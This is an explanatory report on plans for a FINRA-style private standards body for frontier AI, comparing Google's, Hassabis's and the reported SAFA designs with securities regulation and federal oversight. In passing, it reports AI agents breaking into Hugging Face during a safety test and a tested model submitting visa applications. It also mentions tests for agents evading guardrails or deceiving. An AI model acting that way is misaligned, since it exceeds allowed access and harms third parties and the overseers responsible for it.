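# FINRA as the model for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

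## The proposal, the planned body and the regulator they copy

According to press reports from September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set safety standards for the most capable AI models. People in the field call these frontier models and the companies that build them frontier developers, but disagree about where the frontier begins. The three companies are American frontier developers. Google makes Gemini, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. They are modelling SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States.

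OpenAI traces the plan to Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. His essay of 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body that would test frontier models before release, under federal oversight and funded mostly by the industry. Google had proposed a similar body, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), less than three weeks earlier. All three designs draw on FINRA, but only the September plan leaves the government out.

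### FINRA

A brokerage firm, which the law calls a broker-dealer, trades securities such as shares and bonds for customers or for itself. Anyone who wants to run one in the United States deals mostly with FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation. This is a private body, made up of the firms it regulates, that writes and enforces rules for them. In American securities law, such a body works under a statute and a federal supervisor. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes FINRA as an industry-funded self-regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets.

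Stock exchanges policed their own members long before Congress created the SEC in 1934. Dealers who traded outside the exchanges had no comparable body, and there were thousands of them, too many for the young agency to supervise directly. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let these dealers form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. For decades afterwards, a large firm that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange answered to two private regulators, with two rulebooks and two sets of examiners. That ended in July 2007, when NASD took over the exchange's regulation of member firms and the related enforcement and arbitration, and renamed itself FINRA.

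FINRA sets the examinations people must pass to sell securities and keeps the register of those who have passed. Its examiners visit firms to inspect their books, customer records and correspondence, and it uses computers to search stock and options trading data for manipulation. When staff find a violation, they can bring a disciplinary case, which may lead to a fine, suspension or expulsion from the business. FINRA also runs the arbitration forum where customers and brokers settle most of their disputes, and a free public database where investors can look up a broker's record.

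By the mid-2020s FINRA oversaw roughly 3,300 firms, down from about 5,000 at the time of the merger, and more than 600,000 people registered to sell securities through them. It had about 4,000 employees. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than firms under FINRA. The SEC oversees FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and hears appeals from the people and firms FINRA punishes.

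### Google's FARO paper

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, released the company's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) on 25 June. For everyday applications such as chatbots, the paper proposes using existing law, amended where needed. For frontier models, it proposes a new private regulator, the FARO, under a federal agency.

Google offered FINRA as one of many precedents. Others were the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability rules for the power grid under a federal energy commission; the board that oversees the auditors of public companies; the state bar associations; the American Medical Association; and two stock exchanges. Google described them as "private, industry-funded bodies that write and enforce binding rules on their members", with a government agency above them that holds an ultimate veto. Not all of them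 fit that description. Membership in the American Medical Association is voluntary, and state medical boards license and discipline doctors. FINRA and the electricity body fit much better.

The case for a private body rested mostly on staffing and speed. A FARO could pay market salaries and so hire staff who understand the technology, and its employees could hold the security clearances that some of the work requires. It could also help developers coordinate, since each knows things about its own models that the others and the government do not. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Google left open which agency should supervise it, but named the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Energy as candidates.

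A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Google suggested initially defining a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations. It took this placeholder from other regulations and thought it a poor measure of risk. Either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology would promptly replace it with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help someone carry out a cyberattack, or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

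The checking would come in two stages. In the near term, while there are no agreed technical standards, each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out levels of risk and what the company will do at each, how it protects the files that contain an unreleased model, what it does after a serious incident, and who inside the company is responsible. Once a year an independent auditor would check whether the company had kept to its framework. Google called this a "procedural" audit. It is a modest check, because a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had kept to the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. In the later stage, once the FARO had adopted its own standards, auditors would examine the models against those.

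The audits would include three protections for the companies. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, to limit the risk of leaking trade secrets. The company could respond to the findings and submit a plan of correction before the auditor finished the report. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence. Google did not specify a fine, suspension or other penalty for a company that ignored the result.

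It is hard to tell how compulsory the scheme would be. The precedents in the paper have binding rules, and Google wanted the FARO to verify safety practices before a launch on the American market. But Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, the short post that accompanied the paper, wrote of "independent, voluntary audits". In the paper itself, developers "could" hire auditors in the near term and "could be required" to submit their models to the fuller audits later. Google probably meant the scheme to start as voluntary and become more binding over time. There is less doubt about funding. Google listed industry funding among the common features of its precedents, and when Walker appeared on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the host introduced the FARO as a privately funded organisation staffed by technical experts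 and overseen by the federal government.

### Hassabis's Standards Body

Hassabis published under his own name, and his essay is much shorter than Google's paper. He bases his case for a new body on uncertainty. He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is probably only a few years away. He also thinks developers are in a commercial and geopolitical race in which the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He wrote that frontier models already create cybersecurity problems and that nuclear and biological risks may follow. When experts disagree and the stakes are this high, he thinks policy should try to gain some time.

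The United States would set up what he called a Standards Body, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation "much like" FINRA. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers release models for anyone to download and modify. Funding "would need to be substantial", he wrote, to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. Most of the money would likely come from industry.

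The Standards Body would first choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would be a frontier model, and the organisation behind it would become a "Frontier Lab". There would be no threshold for training computation or company size. The rule could apply to open or closed models from any country, but models below the thresholds, such as a typical one from a startup or a university, would be exempt. Hassabis expected the title to carry prestige, so developers might want it. The Standards Body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research.

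At first, developers would voluntarily share a model with the Standards Body for review up to 30 days before releasing it. Hassabis gave no minimum, so a developer could hand a model over two days before launch and still be within the limit. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests related to national security. The assessments would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk domains. For agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, the tests could look for attempts to get around safety guardrails and for signs of deception. They could also check for good practices, such as keeping a model's written reasoning readable to humans.

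The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter at first, because models quickly become too capable for them. The body would initially develop the tests in consultation with the developers. Hassabis recognized that a developer who knows a test can train a model for it, and the score then shows little about the model. He therefore wanted the body to gain enough expertise to write its own tests and withhold them from the companies.

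Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", the voluntary stage would end, and a frontier model would have to pass it to go on sale in the United States. This is the strongest element in the proposal, but Hassabis did not explain who would judge that the assessment had proved itself, or what law would allow a private body to keep a product off the market. He mentioned no other sanction, such as a fine for a developer who conceals a result. He also wrote that if the situation became serious enough, the arrangement "could be ratcheted up", to the point where the body would coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier developers, but he gave no trigger or procedure for the slowdown.

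Google's FARO and Hassabis's plan are separate proposals. FARO would first check whether a company follows its own procedures, while Hassabis's plan would have the model itself tested from the first day, though only with the developer's consent. His plan is more demanding and would cost far more to run.

### Who took up the idea

The proposal drew attention at once. On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with input from industry. The next day, in the Fortune column *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) described the idea as gaining momentum and asked whether it was any good. This interest fell short of endorsement. The most important backing came from Hassabis's competitors, who made it public in September.

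On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and credited the idea to Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulator like FINRA. The news agency AFP reported the confirmation in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave the confirmation, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the three companies were already discussing such a body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on developers to coordinate on testing and auditing.

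Amodei also called that day for slower AI development, and The Straits Times listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis among those who supported the call. A body on the FINRA model is a separate proposal, so Musk's support for a slowdown does not show that he supports such a body.

Other developers were less pleased. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, in a blog post of 13 September, disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

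### SAFA as the press described it

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted a federal role, but gave it up after a draft executive order stalled inside the Trump administration.

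Nearly everything public about SAFA's design comes from this one report and its unnamed sources. Other outlets' retellings do not independently corroborate it. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on a standards body, but it did not confirm the details below.

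One of the fullest retellings comes from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, where 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, set out four functions:

- SAFA would support third-party testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the developer deploys it.
- It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. The subject was a live one, since a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models, during a safety test.
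- It would spell out how laboratories are to carry out the safety commitments that they have already made voluntarily. 金融界 describes this as turning the commitments into concrete standards of practice.
- It would set the qualifications for independent auditors, both those who examine models and those who examine the laboratories.

A body could do all four without examining a model itself. The companies' working group was still discussing whether SAFA should run its own safety and capability tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with their developers. 李 reports that some members of the group doubted CAISI has the resources that testing frontier models now requires, and wanted to supplement its work with more tests. The group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the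 testing.

Membership was also undecided. SAFA would choose the standards and benchmarks that decide which models need an assessment, much as in Hassabis's essay. The working group expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. None of the accounts explains what would oblige a company to join, and 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the standards as voluntary.

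The accounts also do not say how SAFA would enforce its standards. Stan noted this gap, which matters to the comparison with FINRA because brokers must follow FINRA's standards. 李 judged SAFA closer to an industry standards organisation than to a regulator. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already founded an organisation of roughly that sort, the Frontier Model Forum, but SAFA was apparently meant to have more power and perhaps a direct role in testing. One person who had been involved in the Forum's work was unimpressed, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body to respond to public worry, and that the body does not necessarily solve the problem.

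The table compares the three designs. "Nothing published" means that the proposal and, for SAFA, the press coverage contain no answer.

| | Google's FARO (June 2026) | Hassabis's Standards Body (July 2026) | SAFA (press reports, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | A federal agency with an ultimate veto; Commerce, Treasury or Energy as candidates | Federal; agency: nothing published | No government oversight |
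| **Membership** | Companies that have developed a frontier model, at first by training computation, later by capability | Any organisation whose model reaches the benchmark thresholds, whatever its country; a duty to join: nothing published | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round |
| **Funding** | Industry; formula: nothing published | Mostly industry; formula: nothing published | Nothing published |
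| **Testing** | Yearly audits of procedure by outside auditors; later, audits of the models against FARO standards | Review of the model up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first, later a condition of sale in the US | Support for third-party tests; SAFA's own testing undecided |
| **Penalties** | Nothing published | In the later stage, no US release for a model that fails; anything further: nothing published | Nothing published |

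The penalties row is the emptiest, and its only entry depends on a law that Congress has not passed. The funding row is odd because nothing is public about who would pay for SAFA or how much, even though Hassabis and Google both treated industry money as a main attraction of the model and three of the richest prospective payers are designing it.

As of early December 2026, SAFA appears to remain a plan. Stan's account of 28 September is among the latest detailed ones, and no report of a launch seems to have followed. The companies' target, the end of 2026 or early 2027, has not yet passed. SAFA has no publicly named chief executive. The working group had discussed candidates by late September, including the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, but accounts differ on how far the search had gone. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about the job, while 李 cautioned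 that nobody had yet contacted some of the people on the list.

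## Government authority behind a private regulator

FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry because Congress passed a law that allows it to and the SEC supervises how it does so. SAFA, as the press described it in September, would have neither such a law nor a government supervisor.

### What makes a self-regulatory organisation

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a self-regulatory organisation as a national securities exchange, a registered securities association or a registered clearing agency (which settles trades). For a few purposes, the definition also includes the board that writes rules for dealers in municipal bonds. FINRA is a registered securities association. A group of companies that has drawn up rules and agreed to keep them therefore becomes a self-regulatory organisation only if it registers with the SEC, which can refuse.

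The Maloney Act of 1938 added the conditions for registering an association to the Exchange Act, as section 15A. An association must be able to make its members obey both the federal securities laws and its own rules. It must give members a fair say in choosing its directors, divide its fees fairly among them, and give anyone it accuses notice of the charge and a chance to answer. Its rules should aim to prevent fraud and protect investors, and they may not fix commissions or restrict competition more than the Act's purposes require. Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has to belong to one.

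People often confuse self-regulators with other kinds of organisation that set standards for an industry. The practical difference is what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

| Kind of body | Example | What it does | What a company risks by defying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-regulatory organisation** | FINRA | Writes and enforces rules for its members under federal supervision | A fine, suspension or expulsion from the business |
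| **Trade association** | The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association | Lobbies and speaks for its members | At most, its membership |
| **Technical standards body** | The International Organization for Standardization | Publishes specifications for anyone to use | Nothing, unless a law or a contract requires the standard |
| **Accreditation body** | The ANSI National Accreditation Board | Judges whether laboratories and certifiers are competent | Its accreditation, and the customers who insist on one |
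| **Public agency** | The SEC | Makes and enforces rules under powers from Congress | Government penalties and court orders |

### The SEC's powers over FINRA

Most of the SEC's control over FINRA comes from section 19 of the Exchange Act. When FINRA wants to change a rule, it files the change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days, which it can extend to 90, to approve the change, reject it or open formal proceedings. Proceedings can run until 240 days after publication. The SEC must approve a change that is consistent with the Act, even if it would have preferred a different one. Some routine changes, such as those to fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

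The SEC can add to, amend or delete FINRA's rules through its own rulemaking, even if FINRA hasn't proposed the change or disagrees with it, but it has rarely done so.

The SEC also reviews FINRA's penalties. A firm or person FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. The SEC makes its own findings on the evidence and can reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it. It can review a case even if nobody has appealed.

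Finally, the SEC can discipline FINRA itself by censuring it, limiting what it does, removing its officers or directors, or suspending or revoking its registration. In 2011 the SEC found that the head of FINRA's Kansas City office had caused staff to alter the minutes of three meetings only hours before handing them to SEC inspectors. The SEC ordered FINRA to hire an independent consultant to review how it handled documents.

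FINRA's Rule 2165 went through the ordinary approval process. Before the rule, a broker who suspected that someone was defrauding an elderly customer might still have to send the money when the customer asked for it, because holding it back could break FINRA's own rules. In October 2015 FINRA published a draft rule that would let firms pause such a payment, and asked for comments. It revised the draft and filed it with the SEC on 19 October 2016. The SEC published it on 7 November, took comments, and approved it on 3 February 2017. The rule took effect on 5 February 2018. It lets a firm hold a suspicious withdrawal for up to 15 business days, and for 10 more if the firm's own review supports the suspicion. It covers customers who are 65 or older, and adults whose impairment makes them unable to protect their own interests.

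The process took 28 months, of which the SEC's review took less than four. FINRA spent most of the rest consulting on its own draft and giving firms time to prepare. Even a four-month federal review would be too slow for AI tests, which Hassabis wanted to change perhaps every quarter. An AI law could borrow the arrangement for routine changes. A new test would take effect at once, and the supervising agency would have a fixed period in which to suspend it.

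### The constitutional limit

American courts have held that Congress may not simply hand government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set wages and hours that bound the rest of the industry. Congress then passed a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission. Federal appeals courts later upheld the Maloney Act on similar reasoning.

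Litigation over horse racing shows that a private regulator's constitutionality can depend on the details of the government's power over it. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write national safety and anti-doping rules for the sport, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, and had little power to change one. A federal appeals court held this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022, contrasting it with the SEC's power to rewrite FINRA's rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC a similar power. In 2024 the same court accepted the authority's rulemaking but still objected to its enforcement powers. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2025 and told the lower court to reconsider.

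In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a Utah brokerage firm challenged FINRA's own enforcement. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ordered Alpine expelled for, among other things, taking customers' securities and charging unreasonable fees, including a $5,000 monthly account fee. The panel also ordered Alpine to stop. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, FINRA staff accused it of violating that order more than 35,000 times and began an expedited case to expel it immediately. Alpine argued in federal court that FINRA was exercising government power unconstitutionally.

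On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, barred FINRA from carrying out an expulsion of Alpine until the SEC had reviewed it or the time to ask for review had run out. The majority thought Alpine was likely to win its argument that an expulsion from the expedited case couldn't take effect before SEC review. An expelled firm can't lawfully stay in business, so Alpine might have closed by the time the SEC decided that FINRA was wrong. The majority let the FINRA case continue, but Judge Justin Walker would have stopped it because he thought FINRA's hearing officers were probably exercising executive power that the Constitution keeps for the government.

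The D.C. Circuit's ruling was preliminary and didn't decide whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. Later that month, the Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which concerned a private company that helps run a federal telephone subsidy. It upheld the arrangement six to three, largely because the company gives advice and does calculations while the federal agency makes the decisions.

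These cases suggest that if Congress let a private body decide which models may go on sale, as in the later stage of Hassabis's plan, courts would probably want a federal agency that could change the body's rules and review a refusal before the developer suffered serious harm. Delaying a broker's expulsion protects the broker at some risk to its customers, but delaying a ban on a dangerous model could defeat the purpose of the ban, a difficulty FINRA faces less often. The law might therefore have to let the agency itself issue the emergency order.

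### The draft order that stalled

No agency has the SEC's role for AI. The SEC couldn't simply take it on, because section 15A covers only associations of brokers and dealers. Trump could have used an executive order, as he did for AI on 2 June 2026, but that would be a weak substitute for the Maloney Act. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but not to give a private body power over companies unless Congress has already authorized it by law.

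Nguyen and colleagues say Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the FINRA-style proposal that the administration was considering in July. They thought a body that reported to the SEC could be reasonable, and that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part". They seem to underestimate the difficulty of that choice, given how much of FINRA's power comes from a statute that doesn't cover AI.

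Two retellings of The Information's September report give different reasons why the draft executive order stalled. Stan wrote that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Both may be true, since objections from two such prominent executives could be why too few officials supported the draft. 李 adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. If so, the idea of making SAFA independent of government came partly from the White House.

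### The accord of 29 September

Five days after The Information's report, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Zuckerberg and Huang. The signatories therefore included leaders of the three companies behind SAFA and the two executives who had reportedly helped to stop the draft order.

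The accord has four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
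3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The auditor in the third step examines the company's controls but doesn't have to test the model independently. This is close to the procedural audit in Google's June paper and has the same weakness if the company writes undemanding controls. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

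Trump called the accord "morally binding". He expected the companies to be "policing each other", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had already promised to. The accord's text leaves room for a law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

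Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported only that he was considering a ten-person board. No committee seems to have appeared under that description. On 4 October Trump announced a task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which has taken over much of the work he described. It is unclear whether he meant it to replace the committee. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the SEC, FINRA's supervisor, from 2017 to 2020. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is one of the vice chairs. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members.

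The Force has been more active than the word "voluntary" might suggest. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the Force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. It was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force had also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers.

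On 3 December the Force met the six companies and agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

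Like the SEC, the Force is a federal body whose officials watch what the companies do. But the SEC's powers over FINRA come from a statute and would survive a change of president, while the Force can use only the powers its members' agencies already have. The FTC, for example, can sue a company for deceptive practices, and might be able to treat a broken public promise about safety as one, but the accord is so loosely worded that such a case would be uncertain.

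Some members of Congress want to go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations, which is closer to FINRA's mix of private examiners and public power. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

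None of the three is close to becoming law. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether SAFA fits the definition

SAFA would be self-regulation in the everyday sense, since AI companies would write standards for AI companies, but it would not be a self-regulatory organisation in FINRA's sense. There is no statute under which it could register, and no agency would approve its standards or hear an appeal from a company it treated unfairly.

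SAFA's reported functions fit other rows of the table better. Writing rules for incident reports is the work of a standards body, and setting qualifications for auditors is close to accreditation. If SAFA also tested models, it would be partly a testing laboratory. It could do this useful work without an act of Congress, but a company could then ignore the results without breaking any law.

The constitutional problem in *Alpine* wouldn't arise at first, because SAFA would hold no government power and companies can generally agree to follow private standards within the limits of antitrust law. It would arise if Congress later made SAFA's approval a condition of selling a model. SAFA would then need a supervisor with something like the SEC's powers, and its founders would have to accept an agency that could rewrite their rules.

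### Starting without the government

The best reason to start now is that nobody knows when the government will act. Johnson told reporters that legislative consensus had been "elusive", and that progress in AI had made an earlier House report on the subject obsolete. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that on the day of the accord the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Waiting for a law could mean a year or more without common standards. In the meantime, a private body could write standards and find out which ones work, and Congress or an agency could adopt them later.

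SAFA could also take on an immediate job, setting qualifications for the auditors that the six companies have promised to hire. But the companies' deadline is 31 December, so they will probably choose their first auditors before SAFA has set any qualifications.

Critics doubt that companies under commercial pressure will police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability and regulation. Both were discussing the accord, but their objection applies at least as strongly to SAFA, which, unlike the accord, would have no task force watching it.

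National security is a more specific problem. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that its findings could themselves be national security secrets. A private body can't classify information on its own authority, and its staff need a government sponsor to get security clearances. Without classification authority or clearances, SAFA could still write rules for incident reports, but it would have much more trouble testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

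SAFA could reduce some of these objections by voluntarily copying parts of the Exchange Act. It could publish its draft standards for comment, explain its decisions, and let companies appeal to an outside panel. But it can't give an agency the legal power to overrule it.

The brokers tried a voluntary body too. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the federal law behind their industry's code of fair practice. The following year, with the SEC's encouragement, dealers formed the Investment Bankers Conference to maintain standards by agreement. It had no legal power over firms that stayed out. Its leaders worked with the SEC on what became the Maloney Act, and the Conference then reorganised as NASD, FINRA's predecessor. It is encouraging for SAFA's founders that a voluntary body became a real regulator within three years, but the Conference had a federal agency's support from the start, and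 its leaders wanted the law.

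## Who must join, and who counts as a frontier developer

No law made dealers join NASD when it registered in 1939, but they had a commercial reason to. The Maloney Act let NASD forbid its members to give outsiders better prices than they gave the public, which left dealers outside NASD little room to profit. Some firms stayed out anyway. Congress put them under the SEC's direct supervision in 1964, then ended that arrangement in 1983 and made membership compulsory. SAFA membership would also be voluntary at first, but no one has reported that it would offer a comparable benefit.

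### The duty to join FINRA

Section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act bars a registered broker or dealer from trading securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm does not have to join if it trades only on a stock exchange it belongs to, or deals only in certain short-term business debts, such as commercial paper.

The Act also ties registration to membership. A new firm applies to the SEC, which has 45 days to grant registration or begin proceedings to refuse it, but registration has no effect until the firm has joined. A member that resigns, or that FINRA expels, can therefore no longer do business with the public, even if the SEC leaves its registration in place.

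The SEC can exempt firms from this duty, but one of its exemptions became outdated. Rule 15b9-1 excused a firm that belonged to an exchange, had no customer accounts and, as The National Law Review explains, earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading away from its own exchange. Profits that a firm made by trading for itself through another broker didn't count towards the $1,000. The rule suited floor traders who occasionally had to trade elsewhere, but decades later it also covered firms that traded hundreds of billions of dollars a month. The SEC (2023) narrowed the exemption, having first proposed closing this gap in 2015. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the firms that lost the exemption had to join FINRA or trade only on exchanges where they were members.

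### From voluntary review to a condition of sale

The second stage of Hassabis's plan would do for models roughly what section 15(b)(8) does for brokers. But FINRA admits a firm once and then supervises it, while Hassabis's Standards Body would decide on each frontier model separately, as a drug regulator does with each drug. A developer wouldn't, strictly speaking, have to join anything, and it could have one model approved and the next refused.

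Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, saw practical reasons for a voluntary start. But Kahn quotes him as saying that the plan needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Hassabis gave no date for making it mandatory, and the press accounts of SAFA don't describe a compulsory stage.

Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed Hassabis's proposal, while Altman and Musk both called it "thoughtful". Such praise is weak evidence about who would take part, because it commits a company to much less than handing over an unreleased model would. A voluntary body would probably attract developers already inclined to be careful.

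### Where the line falls

Securities law defines brokers and dealers by what they do, which is trade securities as a business. Congress wrote these definitions, so FINRA's members can't change them, and most firms can tell from their own business whether they qualify. Some cases are still disputed. In 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that extended the term "dealer" to more hedge funds and trading firms, but a federal court in Texas struck it down.

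"Frontier model" is harder to define because it usually means a model among the most capable in existence, and a model can stop being one when better ones come out. The draft executive order that stalled in the summer had the same problem. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes it as covering companies that produce "state-of-the-art models".

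Most laws avoid the problem by counting the computation used in training. The think tank Third Way cites the European Union's AI Act, which sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the placeholder figure Google suggested. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hassabis would use benchmark scores, and SAFA reportedly would too.

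| Criterion | Where it appears | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business activity** | US securities law | A firm usually knows whether it qualifies | New kinds of business may not fit |
| **Training computation** | EU AI Act; first stage of Google's FARO | A developer can estimate it before training | It is a poor guide to what the model can do |
| **Benchmark scores** | Hassabis's Standards Body; reportedly SAFA | They measure the model itself | Nobody knows the score until the model exists, and benchmarks go out of date |
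| **A specific dangerous ability** | Later stage of Google's FARO | It concerns the harm directly | Tests are costly and can miss an ability |

Computation is also becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Through a technique called distillation, a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers and get much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Kahn reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, some people speculated that it had distilled models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

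### What can go wrong with benchmarks

Benchmarks saturate, meaning so many models score near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was a standard measure for several years. In March 2023, a threshold of 80% on MMLU would have included GPT-4 and almost no other model. By December 2024, it would also have included Phi-4, a Microsoft model small enough to run on a good laptop.

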